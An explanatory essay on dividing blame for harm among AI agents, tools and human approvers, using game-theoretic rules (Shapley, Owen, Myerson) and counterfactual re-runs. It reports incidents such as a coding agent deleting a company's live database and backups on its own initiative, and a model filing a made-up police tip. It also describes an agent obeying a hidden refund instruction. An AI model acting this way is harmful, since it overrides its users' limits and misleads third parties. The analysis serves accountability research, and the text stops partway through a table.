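# Dividing responsibility for harm among the agents, tools and human overseers of an AI system

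## Why harm in a chain of AI agents is hard to assign

A composite AI system is a set of AI agents, software tools and people whose outputs feed one another in a single task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes an AI agent as a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. A tool is any program or service that an agent calls, such as a supplier database or a web form. The people in the system are its overseers, who grant permissions, approve actions and can stop the work. When a composite system loses money or destroys data, someone has to decide how much responsibility for the harm to assign to each agent, tool and overseer.

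Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when the agents in a chain belong to different companies. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a chain in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. The first agent selects the others while it runs, so no person chose the combination, and the firm that deployed the first agent may not know which others took part. Reid and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of control. When agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's safeguards cover.

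Harm also tends to come from several faults at once, because people build these systems with layered safeguards. The agent has instructions, its access key has limits, the database has backups, and a person approves the result. One of these safeguards usually stops a single mistake from causing harm. But an agent with broad access and no supervisor can do a lot of damage on its own.

### The PocketOS deletion

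In late April 2026 PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost the live database its customers relied on. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had been using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The outage lasted 30 hours.

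Railway's own account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains how the agent came to delete the database. Nobody had told it to do so; it was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a step towards the fix. On the user's machine it found a token, a string of characters that works as a key to Railway's services, and this one gave access to the whole account. Railway also issues narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to the broadest token. The agent then sent the deletion through an older interface for programs. Someone who deletes data on Railway's dashboard has to confirm it and then has 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface had neither safeguard.

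Crane held Cursor, Claude and Railway responsible. Amine Baba Aissa reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (2026) that online commenters blamed Crane instead. Commenters on Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete a volume, and why this one was working near live data. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their roles.

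### Four questions in one quarrel

People in that argument could disagree about blame without disagreeing about a single event, because they were answering different questions.

Even in this well-documented case, the early accounts were wrong. Crane at first understood that Railway could not recover the data, and Computing reported that the backups had been wiped. Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Crane had his data back by 27 April, which reduced the harm from a permanent loss of three months of customer data to a 30-hour interruption and left less harm to divide. The record is often worse when several agents are involved because, as Srinivasan notes, most exchanges between agents leave no log.

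The usual test of causation is the but-for test. A fault is a but-for cause if, with everything else unchanged, the harm would not have happened without it. Based on public accounts, the deletion had at least three such causes: the agent did not stop to ask, the token covered more than the work required, and the older interface did not hold deletions for 48 hours. If any one of these faults had been absent, PocketOS would probably have kept its database or recovered it quickly. The test identifies all three faults as causes but does not rank them.

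A list of causes does not show how much each party contributed to a harm. Friedenberg and Halpern, in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), first measure the blame of a whole group and then split it among the members. *Who is Responsible?* (2024), which deals with groups of computer-controlled machines that break a safety constraint, assigns each machine a "degree of responsibility" between 0 and 1, and the degrees add up to 1. Both use a formula from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing joint gains and costs. The formula requires a figure for every subset of the group as well as for the whole, and accident reports normally contain much less information than that.

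Responsibility for harm depends on norms as well as on how much each party contributed. An AI agent cannot pay for harm, so its principal, the person or company that answers for it, must pay instead. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company from pleading that its AI caused the harm autonomously, though Srinivasan points out that the statute does not settle which of three companies should pay. The largest contributor also does not always deserve the most blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that a game-theoretic formula for dividing blame may assign more to whoever does more of the task, which can clash with ordinary ideas of responsibility.

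Approvals can also mislead. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users approve single operations, such as one command or one change to a file, while the harm builds up over the whole sequence. A log full of approvals may therefore not show whether anyone agreed to the result. Even when it is clear that a person clicked "approve", what they should answer for depends partly on what they could see on the screen.

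### Who wants an allocation, and what for

An accident investigator wants to prevent the next accident, so the findings should include every condition whose change would have stopped the harm. The investigator doesn't need to divide responsibility into shares that add up to a whole. Abdelwahab takes a similar approach. He goes through the broad token, the immediate deletion and the vanishing backups, and says what Railway has changed or will revisit in each case.

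A developer with limited time to repair the system needs to know which change would improve safety most. If the repair is to retrain the agents, the developer needs a number for each agent's effect on the team's result. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) computes such numbers for teams of language models, with negative values for agents that made the result worse. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses less computation by masking one agent's part in a finished run, keeping the other agents, and comparing the results.

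Companies that connect their agents under a contract want a formula for dividing losses that they can agree on before anything goes wrong and compute from records they both hold. They also need the shares to add up to exactly the loss, because any shortfall would leave someone to absorb the rest, and any excess would let someone profit from the accident.

A court or regulator must compensate the victim, give reasons that the losing side can contest, and consider how its decision will affect the care that the next company takes. Srinivasan lists several ways legislators could help. They could make every developer in the chain liable for the whole harm, divide the harm in proportion to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility unless it shows otherwise. The choice matters because a division that suits one of these bodies can be useless to another.

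### A payment that three parties could have stopped

A company uses a payment agent (A) to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent should check each invoice before it prepares a payment. It gets the supplier's bank details from a vendor-lookup tool (T), and a human approver (H) releases the money. One day the agent fails to check an invoice, the tool returns outdated bank details, and the approver releases the payment without scrutiny. Each party is "at fault" in the narrow, non-moral sense that it departed from its reference behaviour, the conduct with which the analysis compares it.

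The figures are invented. They give expected harm, the average loss over many payments of this kind, in thousands of euros. If the agent is careful, the harm is zero whatever the others do, because a careful agent catches the bad invoice. If the agent is at fault, the harm starts at 60. Stale bank details double it. A careful approver cuts it to a quarter, as if that person caught three bad payments in four. The results form the harm table, which lists the expected harm v(S) for every set S of parties at fault while the others follow their reference behaviour:

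| Parties at fault | Calculation | Expected harm (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|
| None | agent careful | 0 |
| A | 60 × ¼ | 15 |
| T | agent careful | 0 |
| H | agent careful | 0 |
| A and T | 60 × 2 × ¼ | 30 |
| A and H | 60 | 60 |
| T and H | agent careful | 0 |
| A, T and H | 60 × 2 | 120 |

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a very similar quantity for simulated populations of agents. This quantity is how much risk a set of actions adds to a baseline in which every action is safe.

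Holding each party responsible only for the harm its fault does alone would leave 105 of the 120 unassigned. The agent's fault does 15 alone, and the tool's and the approver's do none. The other 105 arises only when faults combine. The tool's fault adds 15 when combined with the agent's, and the approver's fault adds 45 when combined with the agent's. The last 45 arises only when all three faults occur together, because the stale details double a loss that the approver has already failed to reduce.

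### Complementary and redundant faults

Faults are complementary when they do more harm together than the sum of what each does alone. For example, the agent's fault alone causes a harm of 15 and the approver's alone causes 0, but together they cause 60. Layers of safeguards produce this pattern because each working layer limits the damage when another fails.

An incident from July 2026 resembles the row in which only the agent is at fault. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general, according to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false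 tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the tip went into the site's spam and never reached the police. The department also has people vet tips. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. If there had been no spam filter and the person vetting the tip had been careless, detectives could have ended up investigating someone unconnected to the murder.

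Two faults are redundant when either alone would have caused the harm. Suppose the company's agent consulted two lookup tools and paid if either confirmed the account, and both tools held the same stale record. If one record had been corrected, the other tool would still have confirmed the account, and the money would still have gone to the wrong account.

The but-for test wrongly clears everyone when the faults are redundant. The owner of each tool can truthfully say that a correct record in that tool alone would have changed nothing, although correct records in both tools would have stopped the payment. When the faults are complementary, the test implicates everyone, and for amounts that overlap. In the original example, a careful agent would have reduced the expected harm from 120 to 0, a careful approver to 30, and an up-to-date tool to 60. A developer with time for only one repair can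 use these figures to choose it and, if the repairs cost about the same, start with the agent. Two companies cannot use them to split a bill of 120, because the same euros count towards more than one party's reduction.

Three rules assign each party a definite amount of harm. The marginal rule, also called leave-one-out, assigns each party the harm it would have prevented by behaving as it should while the others acted as they did. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, assigns each party the average harm it adds over all the orders in which the parties could have come to be at fault. The Aumann–Shapley rule suits risks that come in degrees. It assigns each party its marginal harm, averaged as all risk levels rise together from zero to their actual values. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this rule to very large populations of agents.

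## Deciding what is divided, among whom, and compared with what

All three rules start from a harm table. Building one means deciding which harm to count, who counts as a party, and what conduct to compare each party's actions with. These decisions can change the shares more than switching rules does.

### Which harm to divide

The simplest quantity to divide is the actual loss, because the victim has a bill for that amount and somebody has to pay it. But actual loss depends heavily on luck. Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip did almost no damage, so dividing the loss would assign almost no responsibility for conduct that could have hurt someone.

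Expected harm, the quantity in the payment example, averages out luck. It suits language-model agents because the same agent can act differently on the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns an agent many times from a chosen step and measures how often the outcome is bad, instead of checking whether the one recorded outcome would have changed.

The choice affects the proportions as well as the total. Suppose the invoice that went wrong in the payment example was among the one in four that even a careful approver would miss. The approver's carelessness made no difference to that payment, so both the marginal rule and the Shapley value assign the approver nothing. Over many payments, the approver's share is 31 per cent under the Shapley value and 33 per cent under the marginal rule, if the marginal charges are scaled to add up to the harm. Switching rules therefore changes the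 approver's share by about two percentage points, while switching from the harm in this payment to expected harm changes it by more than thirty. Often nobody can tell whether a careful approver would have caught a particular invoice, which is a practical reason to prefer expected harm.

Some harm would have happened even if everyone had done their best. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) subtract this harm before dividing responsibility for the rest. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they are certain to crash. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so a crash would still have happened with probability 0.12. Mu and Najib divide only the remaining 0.88, which they call the attributable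 value.

The probability of a crash is 0.12 if both cars brake and 1 if neither does. The Shapley value splits this increase of 0.88 between the cars. Each car's share is the average of what its failure to brake adds when the other car brakes and when it doesn't. The first car's failure adds 0.48 if the second car brakes (0.60 − 0.12) and 0.80 if it doesn't (1 − 0.20), so its share is 0.64. The second car's failure adds 0.08 if the first car brakes (0.20 − 0.12) and 0.40 if it doesn't (1 − 0.60), so its share is 0.24. The first car gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

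Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, also divide a shortfall, the gap between what a team achieved and what the best joint plan would have achieved. One of the properties they want from a method is that the total blame never exceeds this gap. No one is then blamed for losses that even the best joint plan would not have prevented, and the victim bears those losses unless an insurer or a separate rule covers them.

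The division also depends on which kind of harm is measured. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited MDTeamGPT, a team of language-model agents that imitates a medical consultation. They replaced the model behind one agent at a time and measured the effect on diagnostic accuracy and on answers to medical ethics questions. The ranking of agents by effect on accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking by effect on ethics. Replacing the specialist's model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain for any agent. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and ethics by 0.08.

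Lu and colleagues then replaced the models behind the specialist, the triage agent and the agent that reviews the doctors' reasoning. The ethics score rose by four percentage points and accuracy held steady. The exact ranking is not very reliable, because the differences are small and so are the tests (with 100 accuracy questions, 0.01 is one answer). Still, a hospital that divided responsibility for wrong diagnoses could not use the same shares of responsibility for unethical advice.

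### Who counts as a party

It isn't obvious what counts as one party in an AI system. What looks like one agent may combine a model from one company, a prompt from another and a tool from a third. The parties can also be smaller than an agent. Shah treats each step of a single run as a party. In his example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues it. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision made in the step before. Dividing a run into steps helps a developer find what to repair, but no principal is accountable for a step on its own.

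The shares depend on how finely the analyst divides the system. Suppose that a loss of 120 happens only if a vendor's agent and a customer's approver both fail. Each is necessary, so the Shapley value assigns 60 to each. Now suppose the analyst counts the vendor's agent as two parties, a model and a prompt, and the loss requires a fault in both as well as the approver's failure. Each of the three necessary parties then gets 40, bringing the vendor's total to 80. The vendor's share has risen from 1/2 to 2/3 although nobody behaved differently. The marginal rule, scaled so that the shares add up to the full loss, gives the same shares before and after the split.

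*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses this case to prove that no rule can both give every reported identity its exact Shapley value and prevent people from gaining by splitting into several identities. In the paper's general formula, when one of *n* necessary parties splits into *k* necessary parts, its Shapley share grows by a factor of *nk*/(*n* + *k* − 1). With two parties at the start, a vendor counted as ten parts would answer for 10/11 of the loss.

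Burnat and Davidson study payments to people who supply training data and want larger shares, whereas a vendor that has to pay for harm wants a smaller share. When faults are complementary, the vendor would rather present its model, prompt and tool as a single product, while the other side has a reason to list as many of the vendor's components as it can.

When faults are redundant, a vendor may prefer to have its tool counted as separate parts. If the two lookup tools with the same stale record come from different vendors, each vendor gets a Shapley share of 1/2. If one tool is instead counted as a database and a program that reads it, and it returns wrong details only when both are at fault, its vendor's share falls to 1/3. For a class of voting games that includes both of these cases, *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows that splitting one of *n* players in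 two can multiply its share by at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1) and divide it by at most (*n* + 1)/2. With two players the limits are 4/3 and 3/2, and the two examples reach them.

One could instead use the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other parties. When the model and prompt are both necessary, the vendor's share stays at 1/2 after the split. But the customer's share drops from 1/2 to 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the loss assigned to nobody.

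### Grouping parties and linking them

Burnat and Davidson's solution is to group identities that evidence links together and apply the rule to the groups, instead of treating each reported identity as a party. In data markets this evidence can be hard to get, because someone who splits a dataset into non-overlapping pieces leaves no duplicates to detect. In a composite AI system, contracts and billing accounts will often show which components have the same principal.

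The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, also divides each group's share among its members. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) presents it as a two-step calculation. The first step treats each group as a single party. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) defines the value of a set of groups in this step as the value of all their members together. For harm, that is the table entry where every member of those groups is at fault. The second step divides each group's amount among its members, taking into account what each member could do with the other groups. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each group come one directly after another.

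A group's members therefore receive, in total, what the group would receive as one party. *Necessary players and values* (2024) calls this the quotient game property. Putting the model and prompt in one group cancels the effect of the split, and the vendor is again responsible for 60, or 30 for each component.

Grouping also changes the shares in the payment example:

| Grouping | Agent | Tool | Approver |
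|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Agent and tool have one vendor | 56.25 | 18.75 | 45 |
| Agent and approver belong to the paying company | 56.25 | 30 | 33.75 |

If one vendor supplies both the agent and the tool, their combined share falls from 82.5 to 75. The approver's share rises from 37.5 to 45, because the approver now comes either before both components, adding nothing, or after both, adding 90. If the paying company runs the agent itself, the tool vendor's share rises from 22.5 to 30. So the Owen value removes the dispute over how many components a vendor has, but the companies can still argue over which components belong together. Grouping by principal is a sensible default when the shares will become payments.

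The Myerson value, also from 1977, deals with parties that cannot affect one another directly. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) points out that limited communication between agents restricts which of them can act together. Roger Myerson drew the parties as points in a graph, with a line between any two that communicate. If a set of parties splits into unconnected pieces, its value is the sum of their values, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this adjusted table.

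Two properties uniquely determine it, according to *New allocation rule based on graph structures* (2025). Component efficiency means that the shares within each connected piece add up to that piece's value. Fairness means that adding a link between two parties changes both of their shares by the same amount.

In the payment example, the Myerson and Shapley values are the same. The tool and the approver each communicate only with the agent, so they are unconnected without it, but the table already gives them a joint harm of zero. The Myerson value doesn't undo a split either, since a model, a prompt and an approver linked in a chain are still three necessary parties with 1/3 each. It helps when the table's figures are estimates. If an analyst had estimated a harm of 20 for the tool and approver without the agent, the Myerson value would set it to zero. Figures from actual runs of the system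 should already reflect missing links.

### What each party is compared with

To determine what a party's fault added to the harm, the analyst needs to know what the party would have done otherwise. Researchers answer this in different ways. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) groups together methods that delete, replace or neutralise an event, although each compares the event with something different.

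Comparing the system with what would happen if a component were absent is closest to ordinary cooperative game theory, where a player either joins or stays out. This comparison suits a company deciding whether to keep an agent. But when it is used to assign responsibility for harm, any component that the system cannot run without looks responsible for everything the system does, because removing it stops the work. *Agent That Matters* found this pattern in MetaGPT, a simulated software company made of agents. The product manager was a "veto player", an agent without which the team achieves nothing, while the quality-assurance engineer added little or even made results worse.

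The absence of a component can also be ambiguous. If the lookup tool in the payment example were missing, the agent might make no payment, or it might use the bank details printed on the invoice. The harm would be zero in the first case and possibly large in the second, so the analyst has to specify what the system does without the tool. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) raises a related objection. Removing an agent and rerunning the system can change what every later agent reads and therefore how it responds. The paper instead traces how content passed from agent to agent in the original run. This avoids reruns, but some agents with little influence on the content of the answer had a large effect on failure, which is what matters for dividing harm.

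The payment table compares each party's conduct with careful conduct. The advantage of this comparison is that a party that behaved as it should have gets no share. It resembles a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less than the required care. But somebody has to define the required care, and for language-model agents there is often no settled standard. Research on failed agent runs uses a narrow version of this comparison. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, a common definition of the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. They want the comparison run to differ from the original only in the factor that the explanation names. An investigator who blames a stale record would then have to change the record and leave the agent's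 instructions alone.

Substituting another model keeps the agent's role the same and changes only the model that fills it. This is close to a buyer's question of whether another product would have done better. The result depends on which substitute is used. Lu and colleagues tried five on one benchmark. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. A vendor that could choose the substitute would have a strong incentive to pick a weak one.

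Shah compares an agent's decision with the one the same agent makes when it decides again. This shows whether a bad decision was a matter of chance, and nobody has to specify the correct action in advance. The comparison works badly for an agent that makes the same mistake every time, because the second decision would be just as bad as the first and the agent's fault would seem to have had no effect.

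The most demanding comparison is with the best possible response. Triantafyllou and colleagues use it for single agents and for groups, measuring how much better the outcome would have been if that agent or group had acted optimally while everyone else acted as before. This requires no external standard of care, but it does require a model of what every party could have done. It also makes parties responsible for failing to make up for other people's mistakes.

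The traffic-safety study *Who is Responsible?* illustrates both problems. It recreated three types of crash from US road-safety data in a driving simulator. At each moment before a crash, the method has some vehicles take their safest available action while the rest do what they actually did. From the next moment on, all vehicles drive as safely as possible. The method then uses the change in the probability of a crash to calculate the Shapley value.

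In the first crash, a car hit a pedestrian while another car drove alongside. The car that hit the pedestrian could have stopped, and its share was 1. In the second, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle. Each got 0.5 because either could have avoided the collision by stopping, and a third vehicle nearby got 0. In the last crash, an SUV leaving a petrol station merged into a truck's lane. The SUV's share was 1 because the truck's only option in the model was to continue in its lane. If braking had also been an option, the result might have been different.

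The study leaves out traffic law and convention, an omission noted in its discussion. If the car making the U-turn had a duty to give way and the motorcyclist broke no rule, a comparison with careful conduct would assign all responsibility for the crash to the car. A comparison with the best possible response still assigns half of it to the motorcyclist.

In Mu and Najib's two-car example, the choice of comparison affects the shares more than the choice of rule. If we compare each car with the best possible response, the first car gets 73 per cent of the divided amount under the Shapley value and 67 per cent under the marginal rule, with the marginal shares scaled to add up to 100 per cent. If we instead compare each car with its absence, both rules give each car 50 per cent, because there is no crash if either car stays off the road.

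### An experiment on agent teams

Lu and colleagues tested how much the comparison matters in working teams of language-model agents. They used four benchmarks: planning in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office tasks (WorkBench), research in a fixed set of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five specialised workers. The workers did not communicate in the independent layout, and they all shared findings in the decentralised one. The centralised layout added an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks and writes the final answer. The hybrid layout had both an orchestrator and direct links between workers.

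The researchers removed agents, asked an AI judge to estimate the effect of removing them, replaced their model (GPT-5.4) with GPT-OSS-120B, or gave them an improved prompt. For each of these four methods, they evaluated the possible subsets of the team on 100 tasks, in three runs, and calculated each agent's effect on task success.

The researchers measured how concentrated the effects were using normalised entropy, which is 0 if one agent accounts for everything and 1 if all agents count equally. In the centralised layout on PlanCraft, the Shapley values had an entropy of 0.580 when the researchers removed agents and 0.929 when they replaced models. In every layout with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator did the most damage, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34. Replacing its model had an effect between −0.04 and +0.03, so it hardly mattered which of the two models filled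 that role.

The entropy result is less solid than the result for the orchestrator. With leave-one-out instead of the Shapley value, the PlanCraft figures reverse, to 0.534 for removal and 0.387 for replacement. Replacing a model usually changed success very little, so the entropy may depend on noise.

The results differed again when the researchers improved agents' prompts instead of removing agents. In the removal tests on LiveCodeBench, the coder was by far the most important worker, with Shapley values of −0.62 and −0.64 in the two layouts without an orchestrator, but improving its prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03. A developer who used the removal figures to choose which prompt to improve would probably start with the wrong one.

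Lu and colleagues also compared the effect of the rule with that of the other choices. They ranked agents by four rules (leave-one-out, Shapley, Owen and Myerson), changed the highest-ranked agents one after another, and averaged the team's success along the way. Within a setting, the four rules typically differed by 0.009, and never by more than 0.040. Within the same benchmark, the average for the Shapley ranking ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 across kinds of change and layouts. Part of that range is due to better prompts helping a team and missing agents hurting it. The test also measures whether a ranking picks useful agents to change, so two rules could do equally well on it and still divide responsibility differently.

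The AI judge was meant to reduce the expense of running every subset of a team, but it mostly overestimated how well teams would do with agents missing. On PlanCraft, its predictions for individual tasks were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases. Lu and colleagues measured how well the predictions matched the actual results using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. In the centralised layouts, R² was negative for all four judge models on PlanCraft (from −11.93 to −39.48), WorkBench and LiveCodeBench, but positive for two of the four on BrowseComp-Plus.

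The judges were better at ordering the subsets from worst to best. In the centralised PlanCraft teams, the rank correlation between their ordering and the results of real removal was 0.67 to 0.80. That may be enough to decide which agent to examine first, but the rules for dividing harm require the amounts. More capable judges did not reliably do better, and neither did judges that reviewed their own answers or voted over several attempts.

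## Establishing what would have happened otherwise

An accident provides evidence about only one row of the harm table. In the payment example, this is the last row, where all three parties were at fault. The other seven rows describe payments that never took place. AI judges estimate the harm in those rows too inaccurately, so an investigator has to run the system again with some of the faults corrected.

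### Recording a case and running it again

The re-runs depend on what the system recorded. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for investigating harm by AI agents and lists five kinds of event to capture: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and task delegations. The record also needs the model's version, its random seed and sampling settings, and every tool response. According to *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026), ordinary monitoring software keeps a log but cannot reproduce a run from it. Models choose their words partly at random, and the outside services they call change over time.

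To re-run a case, the investigator restores the state just before a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agents make every later decision again. Shah lists five possible changes: sampling the same decision again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's response, editing the history that the agent reads, and switching to another model. In the payment example, replacing the outdated bank details with correct ones gives the row where only the agent and the approver are at fault. Forcing the agent to check the invoice gives the row where only the tool and the approver are at fault. The investigator can't reset a person in the same way, so the rows with a careful approver need other evidence, such as test payments with known errors.

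HANSARD's re-runs instead remove a party's output altogether, so they compare its conduct with its absence.

A re-run must not send real money, so HANSARD answers tool calls with the recorded responses. This works until a corrected agent makes a call that the original agent did not. For example, a careful payment agent might look the supplier up in a company register, and the log would contain no reply. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step and re-executes everything after it, but predicts the results where it has no means of execution. Shah uses simulated tools and does not cover real ones with side effects.

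The re-run also has to start early enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against correcting what an agent reads when the error has already changed the world. If the investigator corrects the bank details in the agent's history after the payment has gone out, the agent will read the correct details even though the money is in the wrong account. The re-run should start before the agent looks up the details.

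### Repeating the re-run

A single re-run per row can mislead because the outcome is partly random. *CausalFlow*, for example, tries several corrections of a step and counts the step as responsible if any one of them makes the task succeed. If each correction had a 10 per cent chance of success for unrelated reasons, ten attempts would wrongly implicate the step 65 per cent of the time. Shah instead uses the rate of bad outcomes and reports an interval around it.

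Suppose the company tests careful approvers with 100 bad payments and they release 25. The 95 per cent interval for the true release rate is 17.5 to 34.3 per cent. The expected harm when only the agent is at fault, which the table gives as 15, could then be from 10.5 to 20.6. The approver's Shapley share, 37.5 in the exact table, could be from 32.8 to 41.2. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side would take about 1,800 test payments.

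Re-running from an early step also redoes every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter only because a later decision happened to come out differently. Shah proposes looking for the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

This rule picks out one step, so Shah uses the Shapley value for harm that several steps cause together. In an artificial test, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact answer of 0.455 each, and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. Shah has tested the method only on two artificial models of this kind.

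### The cost of a full table

Each of *n* parties is either at fault or not, so a full harm table has 2ⁿ rows and takes 2ⁿ runs times the number of repeats per row. The marginal rule needs only *n* + 1 rows, one with every party at fault and one for each party with only that party's fault corrected.

The Shapley value is an average over the possible orders of the parties, so an investigator can estimate it from a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, the investigator runs the system with every party following its reference behaviour, then switches the parties to their actual conduct one at a time, running the system again after each switch. This takes *n* + 1 runs for *n* parties. The change in harm when a party switches is one observation of what that party adds, and the average of these changes over many orders estimates the party's share.

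| Parties | Rows in the full table | Runs for the full table, 100 per row | Runs for 1,000 sampled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million | 21,000 |

If each run ends in either the full loss or none, sampling 1,000 orders gives every share a margin of error of at most about six per cent of that loss, however many parties there are. For three parties, the full table takes fewer runs. For ten, the gap between the two methods is smaller than these figures suggest, because a full table uses each row to calculate every party's share, so fewer repeats can be enough. For twenty, only sampling is practical.

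Shah's program runs the system again whenever the same set of parties comes up in a new order. Reusing the earlier result would save money but make the shares of responsibility look more certain than they are.

Testing every event in a long log takes many re-runs, even if events are tested one at a time rather than in combination. Kang, Cha and Weon (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* that the number of re-runs grows in proportion to the number of events, which rules out testing them all in a large system.

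### When a re-run no longer matches the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring a saved state reproduces the original run. They used 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random. A fixed rule chose the actions instead of a language model. Restored copies that started from the same random seed agreed in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

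The saved state had left out how far the random-number generator had advanced. Once the researchers saved that as well, all 24 restored runs matched the original. The final grade was the same throughout, so checking only the outcomes would not have revealed the error. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed it either.

Estimating expected harm requires a looser match between the re-runs and the original. Each outcome must come up as often in the re-runs as it did in the original system, but the re-runs need not repeat the original step by step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to run the case again unchanged, measure how well it matches the original, and publish the result. They found no such measurement in any of the re-running methods they reviewed.

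Models accessed over the internet are harder to re-run. Shah notes that their answers vary even at the least random setting, because providers process requests in batches and batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. Repeated runs can average out this variation, but not correct for changes the provider makes to the model without telling users.

Suppose the payment agent's vendor updates the model after the accident, and the new version checks nearly every invoice. If the agent decides again in each re-run, every row of the table will show almost no harm, and there will seem to be no responsibility to divide. The investigator could hold the agent's recorded decision fixed, but any later decisions would still come from the new model. The investigator could detect the problem by re-running the case unchanged only if they knew how often the old version went wrong, and they can't learn that from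 one accident.

Sardianos and colleagues conclude that a party's effect may then be impossible to estimate, and that investigators should withhold the causal claim instead of reporting a meaningless interval. The effect is easier to estimate for a company that keeps its own copy of the model. Shah observed that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, produces exactly the same output each time it is given the same input.

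### Finding the fault from the log alone

Because re-runs are expensive and sometimes impossible, many researchers ask a language model to read the log and identify the agent at fault. The Who&When benchmark made this a standard test in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step that would have led to success if corrected. The 126 shorter logs average about nine steps, while the longer, hand-crafted ones average 50.

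The three original methods did slightly worse than chance on the shorter logs. Choosing a step at random finds the right one 19 per cent of the time, while the methods found it 16 to 18 per cent of the time, according to figures collected in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, improved on this by having the model shortlist suspicious steps before choosing one. On the shorter logs, even a random shortlist produced most of the gain. Liao and colleagues trace how an error passes from step to step, pick at most four candidates, and ask a model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. The model judges this from the log alone, without rerunning anything.

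Newer models do about as well with simple prompts, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found in October. The table gives the percentage of logs for which each method named the right agent or step:

| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
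| Whole log in one prompt (2025 method) | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
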